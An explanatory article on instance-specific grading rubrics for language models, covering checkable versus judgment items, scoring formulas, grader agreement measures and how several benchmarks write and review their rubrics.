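# Checkable Items and Judgment Items in Prompt-Specific Grading Rubrics

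## What is an instance-specific rubric, and what does it mix?

A rubric is a list of the things a grader looks for in a piece of work, usually with points attached to each. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Han, Yan and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational measurement, where a rubric turned a marker's unspoken sense of quality into criteria that a second marker could apply. Developers of language models, the programs behind chat assistants, now use rubrics in much the same way to grade what the models write, and they also train the models on the grades.

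A person gives the model a *prompt*, which may be a question, an instruction or a whole conversation, and the model returns a *response*. Each line of the rubric is an *item*, a statement that a response either meets or fails, such as "states the new rent". Each item has a *weight*, the number of points it is worth, which is negative when the item describes a fault. A grader gives each item a *verdict* of met or not met. The grader may be a person, a second language model (a *model judge*) or a short piece of code that applies a fixed rule (a *verifier program*). The score is the sum of the weights of the met items. When developers use the score in training, it becomes the *reward*, the number that the training procedure tries to raise.

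An *instance-specific* rubric is written for a single prompt, though it can score any number of responses to that prompt. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) places rubrics on a scale from principles that hold for every prompt to criteria for just one. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 legal and finance professionals wrote 1,100 tasks, each with its own rubric of 10 to 30 items, for 19,356 items in all. One item requires the correct formula for a bank's liquidity ratio, which would be useless for grading almost any other prompt. In the experiments in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a fixed list of generic items such as "response is concise" did worse as a training reward than instance-specific rubrics. The paper also lists as an advantage of rubrics that they cover both objective and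 subjective aspects of quality. The same rubric can therefore check whether a response includes a particular figure and judge the tone of the whole response, with both verdicts added into one score.

### Why rubrics entered training

The most dependable training rewards come from checking answers. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced this method as *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. As in earlier methods, the trainer samples responses from the model and rewards the good ones, but a checking function replaces the reward model, a neural network that predicts which responses people would prefer. The function can be simple. For mathematics, the evaluation notes of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describe a rule-based grader that extracts the final answer from a marked box, rounds it if necessary and compares it with the correct value. For code, the trainer runs the program against test cases.

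Many such systems learn from the reward through *group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for its mathematics model. The trainer has the model answer one prompt several times (Gunjal and colleagues used 16 responses) and scores each answer. It then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a calculation that *OR Else* (2026) gives in full. Training makes answers with a positive result more probable and those with a negative result less probable, with a limit on how far one update can move the model. For example, if 4 of 16 answers to an algebra problem are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right, every deviation is zero and the model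 learns nothing from the rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that only a response's score relative to the others for the same prompt matters.

Checking a response requires something definite to check it against, which mathematics and programming supply. A letter or a piece of medical advice does not, because many different responses can be valid while each satisfies only part of the request, as *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) describes. The older remedy was the reward model. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* notes that a reward model needs a large volume of human comparisons, combines every dimension of quality into one preference, and can come to favour length or formatting for their own sake. Rubrics keep the checking but don't require a single correct answer. Gunjal and colleagues formalise the connection by treating an exact-answer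 reward as a rubric with one item of weight 1. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), rubric rewards depend strongly on the quality of whatever gives the verdicts.

Some prompts are too broad even for a prompt-specific rubric. *QUBRIC* (2026) gives the example "explain machine learning", where no list could cover the valid responses, so the rubric writer falls back on vague items that judges cannot apply consistently. A worked example therefore needs a narrower prompt.

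### A letter to a tenant

A landlord asks a model for a letter telling a tenant that the rent rises from 1,200 to 1,236 euros on 1 March. An author might write this rubric for it:

| Item | Weight | What settles the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| States the new rent | +8 | Code: looks for 1,236 |
| Gives the rise correctly as 3% | +5 | Code: looks for the percentage |
| States the date | +5 | Code: looks for 1 March |
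| Is under 150 words | +2 | Code: counts words |
| Gives a reason for the rise | +4 | Reading, with little judgment |
| Is clear to a lay reader | +4 | Judgment |
| Has a courteous tone | +4 | Judgment |
| Threatens eviction | −6 | Reading, with judgment if the threat is veiled |

The positive weights add up to 32. A program can award 20 of those points, since one item requires calculating a percentage (36 divided by 1,200) and the other three require finding a string or counting words. The code also has to accept 1.236 for the new rent, as many European landlords would write it. Another 4 points go to giving a reason. Somebody has to read the letter to find one, but two readers will seldom disagree about whether it is there. It is less obvious that the item is a good one, because the landlord gave no reason and a model that makes up "higher maintenance costs" still gets the points. The last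 8 points, a quarter of the total, depend on judgment, since readers may reasonably disagree about whether the letter is clear and courteous.

The weights fit the bands that Akyürek and colleagues gave their rubric writers, in which +8 to +10 marks something essential, +4 to +7 something that materially strengthens the response, and +1 to +3 an optional extra. Negative weights have matching bands. A weight of −6 treats the threat as a significant error in a response that is still generally valid. A rubric writer who considered the threat harmful or unethical would give it −8 or lower.

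Under the grading instructions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), the judge marks a negative item "met" when the fault is present, and the item's negative weight turns that verdict into a penalty. A judge that takes "met" to mean "good" will reverse its verdict on every negative item.

### From verdicts to a score

Two formulas are in common use. Call the sum of the positive weights P (here 32) and the size of the negative weights N (here 6), and let E stand for the points a response earns after deductions for its faults. The first formula divides what the response earned by the most it could have earned:

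first score = E / P

Akyürek and colleagues use this one and credit it to HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations. The second formula, which Mahmoud and colleagues use as their training reward, also pays for every fault that the response avoids, and divides by all the weights with their signs removed. A response that avoids every fault gains N points, and one that commits a fault forgoes that fault's share, so the sum comes out as:

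second score = (E + N) / (P + N)

| Letter | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| Meets every positive item, no threat | 32/32 = 1.00 | 38/38 = 1.00 |
| Meets every positive item, but threatens eviction | 26/32 = 0.81 | 32/38 = 0.84 |
| Passes the four coded items and nothing else | 20/32 = 0.63 | 26/38 = 0.68 |
| Blank page | 2/32 = 0.06 | 8/38 = 0.21 |
| One line, a bare threat of eviction | −4/32 = −0.13 | 2/38 = 0.05 |

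The blank page earns 2 points because it is under 150 words. If the author rewords the item as "is a letter of under 150 words", the page's score drops to 0 on the first formula and to 6/38, or 0.16, on the second, which still gives the page credit for not containing a threat.

The first formula gives the last row a score below zero. Akyürek and colleagues clip a model's average over all prompts to the range from 0 to 1, so single responses can still score below zero. Clipping each response separately would be harsher for training, because a letter with a threat and a letter with a threat and two further faults could both score zero, and the trainer could not tell which was worse.

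Without clipping, the second score is the first one rescaled and shifted, so on any single prompt the two put responses in the same order. GRPO removes the remaining difference by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Take the first four letters in the table as a group. Their points are 32, 26, 20 and 2, the average is 20 and the standard deviation is 11.2, which gives +1.07, +0.53, 0 and −1.60. The second formula adds 6 to every total and changes the divisor, but gives the same four results. These results are a little alarming because the letter that threatens eviction beats the group's average, so training makes letters like it more probable, and the penalty of 6 points only weakens the push. The curt letter that satisfies only the code is exactly average and gets no push.

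The choice of formula does matter between prompts. The second formula starts each response at N out of P + N, so a rubric with many negative items raises every response's score on that prompt. Scores under the first formula depend on how items are worded. If the author replaces "threatens eviction, −6" with "makes no threat of eviction, +6", the same threatening letter moves from 26/32 to 32/38 under the first formula, and the blank page from 2/32 to 8/38. The second formula gives the same scores with either wording. Akyürek and colleagues give this as a reason for using a normalised score, algebraically the same as the second formula, to compare models on separate categories of item. Within one category a prompt may have only negative items, and the first formula would then divide by zero. Gunjal and colleagues avoid the issue by phrasing faults positively from the start ("the response avoids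 misinformation"). All the weights in Mahmoud and colleagues' training data were positive, so N was zero and the two formulas gave the same scores.

### Measuring whether two graders agree

All these scores assume that another competent grader would have given the same verdicts. Researchers test this by having two graders mark the same responses on the same items. They report the graders' agreement in three main ways, which can give very different results on the same data.

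*Raw agreement* is the share of verdicts on which the two graders match. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for chance by subtracting the agreement expected if each grader marked at random at their own usual rate, then dividing by the maximum possible gain over chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Macro F1* is the average of two scores, one for "met" and one for "not met". The "met" score is twice the number of responses both graders marked as met, divided by the total number of "met" marks they gave. The "not met" score is calculated the same way, so the rarer verdict counts as much as the common one.

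Suppose two graders mark ten letters on two of the items. On each item they disagree about two letters, and each grader marks a different one of those two as "met".

| | Courteous tone | Gives a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both say met | 8 | 4 |
| Both say not met | 0 | 4 |
| They differ | 2 | 2 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.11 | 0.60 |
| Macro F1 | 0.44 | 0.80 |

On tone, each grader passes nine letters out of ten. Two people passing letters at random at that rate would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so 80% agreement is slightly worse than chance, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or −0.11. For macro F1, "met" scores 16/18, or 0.89, but the graders never agreed that a letter was discourteous, so "not met" scores 0 and the average is 0.44. On the reason, each grader passes half the letters. Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is 0.30/0.50, or 0.60,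 and both halves of macro F1 are 0.80. Ten letters are far too few for a real study, but at any sample size, raw agreement makes graders look more consistent than they are when nearly every response passes an item.

The figures in the second column are close to those for experts. Two experts who marked the same responses for Akyürek and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.589 and a macro F1 of 0.813. The macro F1 alone might make their agreement look much better than the kappa implies.

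None of the three measures shows the direction of the errors. The weakest judge Mahmoud and colleagues tested matched a panel of stronger models on 61.9% of medical verdicts. It passed an item the panel had failed in 37.1% of verdicts, and failed an item the panel had passed in 1.0%.

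## What makes a rubric item checkable?

Researchers call some rubric items "verifiable", "objective" or "hard", and call others "fuzzy", "subjective" or "soft". The labels sound interchangeable, but they depend on at least four different questions:

- Can code decide the item without anyone reading the response?
- Does a *reference* exist, meaning a correct value or text that the grader can compare the response with?
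- Would competent readers give the same verdict?
- Is the item binding, so that a response that fails it is unacceptable, or does it describe a quality that a response has to some degree?

A *checkable item* is one whose verdict follows from comparing the response with a stated fact, value or rule. A person, a model or a program may make the comparison. If a program can make it, the item is also a *program-checked item*. A *judgment item* is one on which competent graders may reasonably differ. Neither definition depends on whether the item is binding or important.

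### Four questions about one letter

For the letter to the tenant, the four questions often have different answers.

| Item | Can code decide it? | Reference | Would readers agree? | Binding, or a matter of degree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the new rent | Yes | 1,236 euros | Yes | Binding |
| Is under 150 words | Yes | The limit itself | Yes | Met or failed, but optional |
| Gives a reason for the rise | No | None | Nearly always | Met or failed, useful but not essential |
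| Has a courteous tone | No | None | Not on borderline letters | A matter of degree |
| Threatens eviction | Only for a few set phrases | None | Not if the threat is veiled | Binding for most authors |

Human readers can easily tell whether the letter gives a reason, but a program cannot. A search for "because" would miss "owing to higher maintenance costs" and would accept "please ring in the evening because I work late".

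Suppose the author wants to stop the model from making up reasons and tightens the item to "gives the landlord's real reason". A grader who sees only the letter cannot mark the new item, because the grader lacks a fact rather than because graders have different standards. If the author adds the landlord's note about a new boiler to the item, almost anyone can mark it.

Counting words is exact or very nearly so, though programs differ on whether a hyphenated phrase is one word or two. But exactness doesn't make an item important. The tenant won't notice the difference between 149 words and 151, and the rubric's author gave the item only 2 points.

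Asking whether an item is binding combines two separate questions: how bad it is to fail the item, and whether a response can partly meet it. A response either meets a word limit or doesn't, but the limit may still be optional. A letter can be more or less courteous, yet a landlord may refuse to send one that is rude.

### What the published classifications sort by

*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026), a paper on training models to follow instructions, divides items into hard constraints, which code can verify with fixed rules (a length limit, a required format), and soft constraints, which require interpreting the meaning (a particular style or tone). Under this division, "gives a reason" is a soft constraint, like tone, although readers agree about it almost as well as they agree about an item on the rent.

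Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, call an item verifiable when a grader can extract the relevant content from the response and a program can compare it with a known target, such as an option letter or a time. They call items that still require understanding language fuzzy. A fuzzy item can also have a reference. One of their examples is whether a response conveys the same meaning as a reference text in different words, a comparison that a program cannot make.

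Yu and colleagues separately record whether each item is essential or additional. Even an item checked by a program can be a matter of degree. One of their verifier programs scores text by *edit distance*, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another, and responses with one mistake and with ten can both score above 0.9.

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, classify rubric items in two independent ways. The first separates hard rules from principles. A hard rule is an explicit, non-negotiable requirement, and a response that breaks it is unacceptable. A principle is a quality that a response has to some degree. The second separates mechanical items from semantic ones. An item is mechanical if a program can compute its truth from the text of the response, as with word counts, forbidden terms and arithmetic, and semantic if somebody has to read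 for meaning. They state that an item's type is "independent of how it is checked". If the landlord writes "do not threaten her", that is a hard rule that a grader has to check by reading. A principle can also be mechanical, since a program can compute average sentence length and an author can treat short sentences as a quality that comes in degrees.

Taken literally, the definition of a hard rule excludes a ban on threats in the original letter, because a hard rule must be an explicit requirement and the landlord never mentioned threats. Most people would still call a threatening letter unacceptable. In the training data of Liu and Wang, rubrics average 4.9 items, and 56% of the items are hard rules. That figure is the share of items that the rubric writer, itself a language model, considered binding, rather than the share a program could decide.

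*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) separates required items, bonus-only items, which add reward when a response meets them and otherwise have no effect, and penalty-only items, which can only lower the reward. The paper describes expert rubrics as a "verifiable reward signal", though a language model judges every item. "Verifiable" here means little more than that each item gets a yes or a no, so an item like "has a courteous tone" would qualify.

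*ICBCBench* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for financial research, labels whole tasks "objective" or "subjective" according to whether they have a verifiable answer. The answers to the 80 objective tasks in the public set may be multiple-choice options, numbers or short phrases, while the 40 subjective tasks call for a report. A language model marks both kinds, allowing small tolerances on numbers in the objective tasks. The reports also contain a good deal that can be checked, such as whether a cited page supports the sentence that cites it.

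*TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, 2025), Scale AI's benchmark of tutoring conversations, has 15,220 rubric items, each with several tags. One tag marks whether an item is objective or subjective. An objective item judges the response by an objective standard, such as factual accuracy or the correctness of a step, while a subjective item concerns something like empathy or suitable tone. A second tag marks whether the item is explicit, because the prompt asked for it, or implicit, because the item's author inferred it from the tutoring situation. Most of the items are both objective and explicit.

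The objective tag comes closest to the question about references, but it may not mean that graders agree. Srinivasa and colleagues asked experts to mark responses to 250 of the conversations, and the experts' average agreement with one another was 0.75. That is low enough to raise doubt, though the figure covers all the items together and so doesn't show how much better the objective ones did.

*The subject of the item.* Other labels describe what an item is about. HealthBench, the medical benchmark, labels its items with evaluation axes, and Srinivasa and colleagues have eight evaluation dimensions, among them truthfulness, "conciseness and relevance", and "style and tone". Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *ProfBench*, a benchmark of 80 tasks written by professionals in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, sorted their items into three categories:

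| Category | Share of items | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 62.9% | Finds a pH of 9.05, within 0.05; states that vaccines are among the most cost-effective health investments |
| Extraction | 34.1% | Classifies a school's teaching as inquiry-based |
| Style | 3.0% | Keeps one part of the answer within 100 words; presents the findings clearly |

The categories mix checkable items with judgment items, so the 3.0% is not the share of judgment items. Code can count the 100 words, but "presents the findings clearly" requires judgment. The reasoning category includes a pH that a program can compare with the target once someone has found it in the response.

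Four items from the letter would fall into these schemes roughly as follows.

| Item | *Rubrics to Tokens* | Liu and Wang | Srinivasa and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the new rent | Hard | Hard rule, mechanical | Objective | Extraction |
| Is under 150 words | Hard | Hard rule if the landlord set the limit, mechanical | Objective | Style |
| Gives a reason | Soft | Neither type fits well, semantic | Probably objective | Reasoning, perhaps |
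| Has a courteous tone | Soft | Principle, semantic | Subjective | Style |

No two columns match, so a developer who reads that a rubric is "70% objective" or "70% hard" needs to know whose definition the figure is based on.

### Four hard cases

A rubric item for a patient's question about a new medicine might read "mentions the main side effects". The item concerns medical facts, but two doctors may disagree about which effects are the main ones. Most of that disagreement goes away if the rubric's author lists the effects, say nausea, headache and dizziness. A program would still struggle to check the item, because a response can mention nausea by saying "you may feel sick", and *Rubrics to Tokens* would class the item as a soft constraint with or without the list. The author also still has to judge which effects are main, but does so once, in advance, and that judgment, good or bad, applies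 to every response. If a response names only two of the three effects, the grader must also judge how well it meets the item, unless the author has split the item into three.

Whether a response meets the item "Cites current guidance" depends on the date. Code can find a citation, but the grader needs a list of current guidance or a way to search to know whether the cited document is still in force. Naming the document in the item makes checking easy, but once a newer version replaces that document, a response that correctly cites the new version fails.

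Li and colleagues face a similar problem in grading financial reports. They score how recent and how authoritative the sources are, and they check whether each cited page supports its claim. A page that won't load counts as not supporting the claim. Two graders who agree on every matter of judgment can therefore reach different verdicts on the same report if their web access differs.

Whether a response "is concise" depends on more than its word count. Srinivasa and colleagues define conciseness and relevance by how direct, on-topic and efficient the content is. A 140-word letter that repeats the new rent three times meets the word limit but isn't concise, while a 160-word letter with no wasted sentence exceeds the limit. To judge conciseness, a grader has to decide how much the question needed, and a word limit in the item settles this only for responses similar to the one the item's writer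 had in mind. Under *Rubrics to Tokens*, the word limit is hard and "is concise" is soft, while both would presumably count as style under the categories of Wang and colleagues.

The last case, "the argument is sound", is the hardest, and whether it can be checked depends on the field. A program can check every step of a formal proof, but not of most professional work. For such work, the published examples from Wang and colleagues replace soundness with the results of particular steps. One consulting item gives the formula for a processing fee, and a physics item gives the total that a sum should reach.

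Graders rarely disagree about items of this sort. When two more experts judged 1,127 of the verdicts again, agreement reached 0.912 on *Fleiss' kappa*, a version of Cohen's kappa for three or more graders. That figure covers all three categories, but reasoning items make up nearly two-thirds of the total, so they must account for much of it. The drawback is that the items check results. A response can earn the points despite faulty reasoning if it reaches every listed figure, and can lose them despite a correct argument if it skips a listed step.

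### How reliably can anyone do the sorting?

If the boundary is this unclear, two people sorting the same rubric should often disagree, and so should two models. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) measured this for models. They used HealthBench's 34 consensus items, each of which applies to many conversations. Several items share the same wording, which leaves 30 different texts containing 74 criteria in total. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, three leading models at the time, classed each criterion as factual, procedural or normative (evaluative). The purpose was to test whether evaluative wording is associated with disagreement among physicians, and the study found a weak association.

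The models agreed on 80% of the classifications, but all three labeled most criteria normative, so chance alone would have produced 65% agreement. Fleiss' kappa was therefore about 0.43, which is conventionally considered moderate agreement.

| Model | Share it called normative |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.2% |
| GPT 5.2 | 76.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.6% |

The gap matters more for the factual or procedural share of the material. A developer using Claude would put that share at about 9%, while one using Gemini would put it at 29%, more than three times as high. A majority vote of the three models classified 52 of the 74 (70.3%) as normative. Borgohain and Mariathas advise caution with any result that depends on the share.

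The agreement of 0.43 may well be too low for an instance-specific rubric full of numbers. The consensus items are general by design, and an item such as "states that the new rent is 1,236 euros" is much easier to sort. "Normative" is also a different idea from those in the list above, since every physician may agree on a normative criterion. The 0.43 measures only how far the models agree with one another, not which of them sorted correctly. Newer models might agree more, but there is still no answer key for what "normative" covers.

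Benchmarks that report the share of each item type mostly rely on less-tested labels. The professionals who wrote the items for Wang and colleagues chose the types themselves, with feedback from a reviewer, and could assign more than one type to an item. The kappa of 0.912 measures agreement on whether responses met the items, not on the items' types.

### Is checkability a matter of degree?

The side-effects item became easier to check when the author supplied a list, and "cites current guidance" became easier to check with a search tool. One could argue from these cases that whether an item is checkable depends on the grader's references and tools as well as on the item itself. Since an author can always supply more references and tools, checkability would then be a matter of degree, and a firm division into two kinds would be a convenience.

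Yu and colleagues use verifier programs for types of value such as text, times, lists and positions in an image. The model that writes the rubric may use only the verifiers allowed for the task. For example, a task about reading text in images allows the text verifier, and a task about locating objects allows verifiers for boxes or points. A model judge grades any item whose value has no verifier in that task, so the same wording could be verifiable in one task and fuzzy in another.

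Extra effort by the grader can have a similar effect. When Wang and colleagues compared model judges with their experts, GPT-5's macro F1 on style items rose from 64.8% at its minimal reasoning setting to 79.4% at low, the next setting up. On extraction items it fell from 78.9% to 78.1%. They suggest that style items such as rounding every share price to two decimal places take several steps to verify. The experiment used half the data, and style is 3% of the items, so the improvement rests on about 110 verdicts and may be partly noise. An improvement is still plausible, because a judge that has to answer at once can't work through the prices first.

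The argument has two problems. The first is that if "tools" include a language model, even an item about tone can count as program-checked. An author could have a model read the letter and output "true" if the tone is courteous, then have a program check that the output is "true", without changing anything about the item. Yu and colleagues rule this out by requiring a verifier to check a value taken from the response, never a judgment made by the extracting model. Their example is a statement that a man is wearing a red hat and standing to the left of a bicycle. The rule draws a fairly sharp line based on where the judgment happens, but not a perfectly sharp one, since someone or something still has to find the value. If a letter says "your rent of 1,200 euros will rise by 3%", the grader has to decide whether the letter has stated the new rent.

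The other problem is that references and tools can help a grader reach an answer only if there is one. The share prices either have two decimal places or they don't, whatever the judge's setting, and the landlord had a real reason before anyone wrote it into the item. Borgohain and Mariathas also found that physicians disagreed more where a conversation lacked context, which is the kind of gap that a reference can fill. A model letter would give the grader of the tenant letter something to compare it with for courtesy, but deciding whether the new letter is courteous enough would take the same judgment as before. So the argument holds for how easily a grader can reach an answer, but it is much weaker on whether competent graders would reach the same one.

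Researchers can measure how well people agree on an item without first labelling it. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) used 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages, each scored by three people. On "task quality", which covers verifiable requirements of the task and is the only rubric they call objective, two people's scores correlated at 0.474 on average, compared with 0.357 for linguistic acceptability and 0.364 for hallucinations (made-up claims). They describe the boundary between the objective rubric and the others as "a large change of degree, not a crossing", but they are referring to how closely model judges approach human agreement on each side.

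The hallucination result suggests that an item can be about facts without being objective. Whether a claim is made up is a question of fact, yet people agreed about it no better than they did about language. This is probably because a rater who doesn't know the fact has to look it up or guess, which would make this another case of a missing reference.

For a measure that needs only the human scores, Mukherjee and colleagues take the variation in the raters' scores along each independent direction, λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃, and compute

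d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + λ₃²)

The result is 1 if the three raters' scores are perfectly correlated and 3 if they are uncorrelated. If all three raters spread their scores equally and every pair correlates at r, the formula reduces to 3 / (1 + 2r²). With that simplification, the result is about 2.1 for the objective rubric and about 2.4 for the other two. The gap is in the expected direction but small, and 2.1 is still far from 1. These were general rubrics on short scales, applied to every answer. An item that contains its own reference, such as a pH to within 0.05, should come out much closer to 1.

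## How do rubric authors produce and separate the two kinds of item?

Rubric authors seldom label an item as checkable or as a matter of judgment. They follow writing rules that favour checkable items, and reviewers reword or remove items that break those rules. Experts do this with varying strictness in four benchmarks. HealthBench covers medicine, and PRBench covers law and finance. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests "deep research" systems, which search the web and write long reports. *Xpertbench* (ByteDance's Seed team, 2026) covers seven fields, including education, engineering and healthcare.

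| Benchmark | Who writes the items | Prompts | Items per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 262 physicians | 5,000 | About 10 |
| PRBench | 182 legal and finance professionals | 1,100 | 10 to 30; median 16 in finance, 17 in law |
| ResearchRubrics | Three people in turn, with no model drafts | 101 | 20 to 43; average 26 |
| XpertBench | Experts, starting from a model's draft | 1,346 | Average 17 |

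The HealthBench figure divides the 48,562 items that Akyürek and colleagues list for it by the number of conversations.

### Four ways of working

Physicians from 60 countries wrote the rubrics for OpenAI's HealthBench, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). HTN's news report *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) lists facts that a response needs to include and the avoidance of technical jargon as examples of what the items cover. When a physician names the required fact, most of the grading is settled in advance, but an item on jargon requires the grader to decide whether the particular patient would understand a word like "hypertension". Both kinds of item go into the same list, and the benchmark's five axes don't separate them either. The communication quality axis, for example, covers response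 length, which a program can count, and level of detail, which a grader has to judge.

For PRBench, one expert wrote the question and then the rubric for the final response. About 30% of the questions were conversations with a model, up to ten turns long. The lawyers all held a law degree, and the finance writers had a master's degree, a CFA charter or at least six years' experience. Akyürek and colleagues encouraged these experts to hint at the relevant country or state in the question, partly to make the rubric less subjective. This is sensible because an item such as "gives the correct notice period" has no single answer without a jurisdiction. A second expert edited the draft and sent the first expert comments, and an automated check looked for items that broke the writing rules. Finally, another expert reviewed whether each item was well constructed, accurate and relevant, and agreed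 with 93.9% of them.

ResearchRubrics used three people per prompt. One wrote the prompt and the rubric, another gave feedback until both were satisfied, and a third independently reviewed the result and made the final changes. Sharma and colleagues use "expert" loosely, to mean someone with a strong science or engineering background who is good at designing tasks. Contributors kept to subjects they knew but weren't necessarily specialists in them. No model wrote or suggested any item, because people who start from a model's draft may anchor on it. The benchmark took more than 2,800 hours for 2,593 items, or over an hour per item, though the hours presumably include writing the prompts.

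The ByteDance team let contributors who passed an exam in their field and a trial task submit up to three prompts from their own work, each with a reference answer showing the standard they expected. An internal panel kept only the prompts with clearly definable success criteria and excluded those that depended on subjective preference. Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro then drafted a rubric from the prompt and the reference answer, and the contributor or another expert developed the draft into detailed items. At least one more expert in the field checked every item and sent back any that fell short, and senior experts spot-checked about 30% of the tasks. According to the team, most tasks have 15 to 40 items, but the average in every field is between 15 and 19, so most tasks must be near the bottom of that range and some are probably below it.

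### What "atomic" and "objective" do to a judgment item

Two writing rules recur in these projects. The first is that an item must be *atomic*, meaning it tests exactly one thing. A PRBench item "evaluates exactly one distinct aspect", and an XpertBench item "cannot conflate multiple evaluation aspects". Without this rule, the tenant rubric could include the item "is clear and courteous", and a grader would have no correct verdict for a letter that is clear but rude. Splitting the item solves that problem but doesn't make clarity or courtesy easier to judge.

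Rubric authors don't always follow the rule. One PRBench item, worth the maximum of 10 points, is met only if a response on bank liquidity states all four steps on a list. A response that states three gets no points for that item.

The other rule is that items must be *objective*. PRBench defines this as a true-or-false item on which "a majority of readers should agree". XpertBench is stricter and requires statements that graders can label true or false "unambiguously". Both definitions concern agreement between readers, and neither requires that code can decide the item. The item "has a courteous tone" would meet the PRBench definition, because most readers agree on whether most letters are courteous, but it would fail the XpertBench one, because some letters are borderline.

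An author who wants to reward courtesy under the stricter rule can reword the item as something a reader can point to, such as "thanks the tenant", though a cold letter may also contain a thank-you. An author can also put the judgment into a reference. In PRBench's sample rubric for the liquidity question, one item gives credit for at least three numerical triggers, with examples such as a liquidity ratio within ten percentage points of the required minimum, and another for at least two payment-timing tactics from a list of six. The grader doesn't have to decide whether the warning signs are useful because, as with the listed side effects of a medicine, the author has already made that judgment. But a good tactic that isn't on the list earns nothing.

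The remaining choice is to drop the item. For *RubricBench*, a benchmark for testing rubrics, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had two annotators independently write a rubric for each prompt. A senior reviewer then merged the two, keeping what the annotators agreed on and removing "subjective, ambiguous, or non-essential items". Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no items may poorly fit highly subjective tasks, such as creative writing. The ByteDance team instead excludes the prompt itself, so a request for a wedding speech would probably never get a rubric.

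These rules affect what a benchmark measures. PRBench sorts its items into categories such as legal accuracy, handling uncertainty and practical utility, but has none for clarity or tone. The nearest is instruction following, which includes suiting the answer to an expert or a lay reader. ResearchRubrics has a category for clarity, organisation and tone, and HealthBench has a communication axis. The share of judgment items in a benchmark therefore depends partly on the instructions its rubric authors received, so PRBench's categories don't show that lawyers don't care about clear writing.

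Calling an item objective doesn't guarantee that graders will agree on it, either. Even with PRBench's rule in place, its two expert graders reached a kappa of only 0.589. The 93.9% acceptance rate is compatible with that, because experts can agree that an item is fair and still disagree about whether a response meets it.

### Models as authors

At an hour per item, writing rubrics by hand for tens of thousands of training prompts takes too long, so developers have models write them. In the simplest method, a model reads the prompt and lists what a good response needs. Developers can get a wider range of items by merging drafts from several models or by asking one model several times. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Voices, One Reward* that repeated requests from a single point of view miss the same things, so they have one model write from five points of view.

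The five roles are a user, an expert in the subject, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist. In each role, the model reads the prompt and a sample response, then writes three to seven yes-or-no items with weights from 1 to 3. A program combines the five lists, 15 to 35 items in total, and deletes any item whose text exactly matches an earlier one. The roles cover both kinds of item, because the subject expert is included for technical correctness, and the educator and the linguist are included for clarity and language.

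Fu and colleagues chose not to merge items that are merely similar, because a model would have to judge which ones overlap and could get it wrong. They also consider agreement between roles a sign that a requirement matters. As a result, the same requirement can count twice. One example prompt asks for the investment strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ exchange. An ordinary model-written rubric gives 3 points for listing all the companies, which no response can sensibly do. The five-role rubric gives 3 points for acknowledging that covering every company is impractical and another 3 for acknowledging that the request is too broad or infeasible, so a response that admits the problem once earns 6 of the 25 points.

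Fu and colleagues tested the rubrics by having models use them to choose between responses and counting how often the models chose the one labelled better. Across three benchmarks and five models, the five-role rubrics beat the best alternative by 3.1 to 16.4 percentage points. Using the rubrics as training rewards produced smaller gains of 1.7 points on one benchmark of open-ended tasks and 3.4 points on the hard subset of HealthBench.

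XpertBench's procedure, in which experts rework a model's draft, falls between the two methods. Sharma and colleagues object to such drafts because of anchoring, which they give as a reason for a design choice but did not test. They did test the reverse, having a model expand and rephrase expert-written items, and agreement between model judges and people fell by 15 to 22 points of macro F1. They suggest that the extra wording changed the items' meaning, which seems likely because new qualifiers often change what an item requires.

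### How model-written rubrics compare with human ones

RubricBench is the most direct comparison. Zhang and colleagues took 1,147 pairs of responses from existing datasets in which people had marked one response as better. They chose hard cases, such as pairs in which the worse response was better formatted, more confident in tone, or at least one and a half times as long. Annotators wrote each rubric from the prompt alone. Most rubrics have four to six items.

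Each judge then chose between the responses under three conditions: with no rubric, with a rubric it had written itself, and with the human rubric. For four of the seven judges, the table gives the percentage of pairs on which the judge chose the response people preferred.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
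| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

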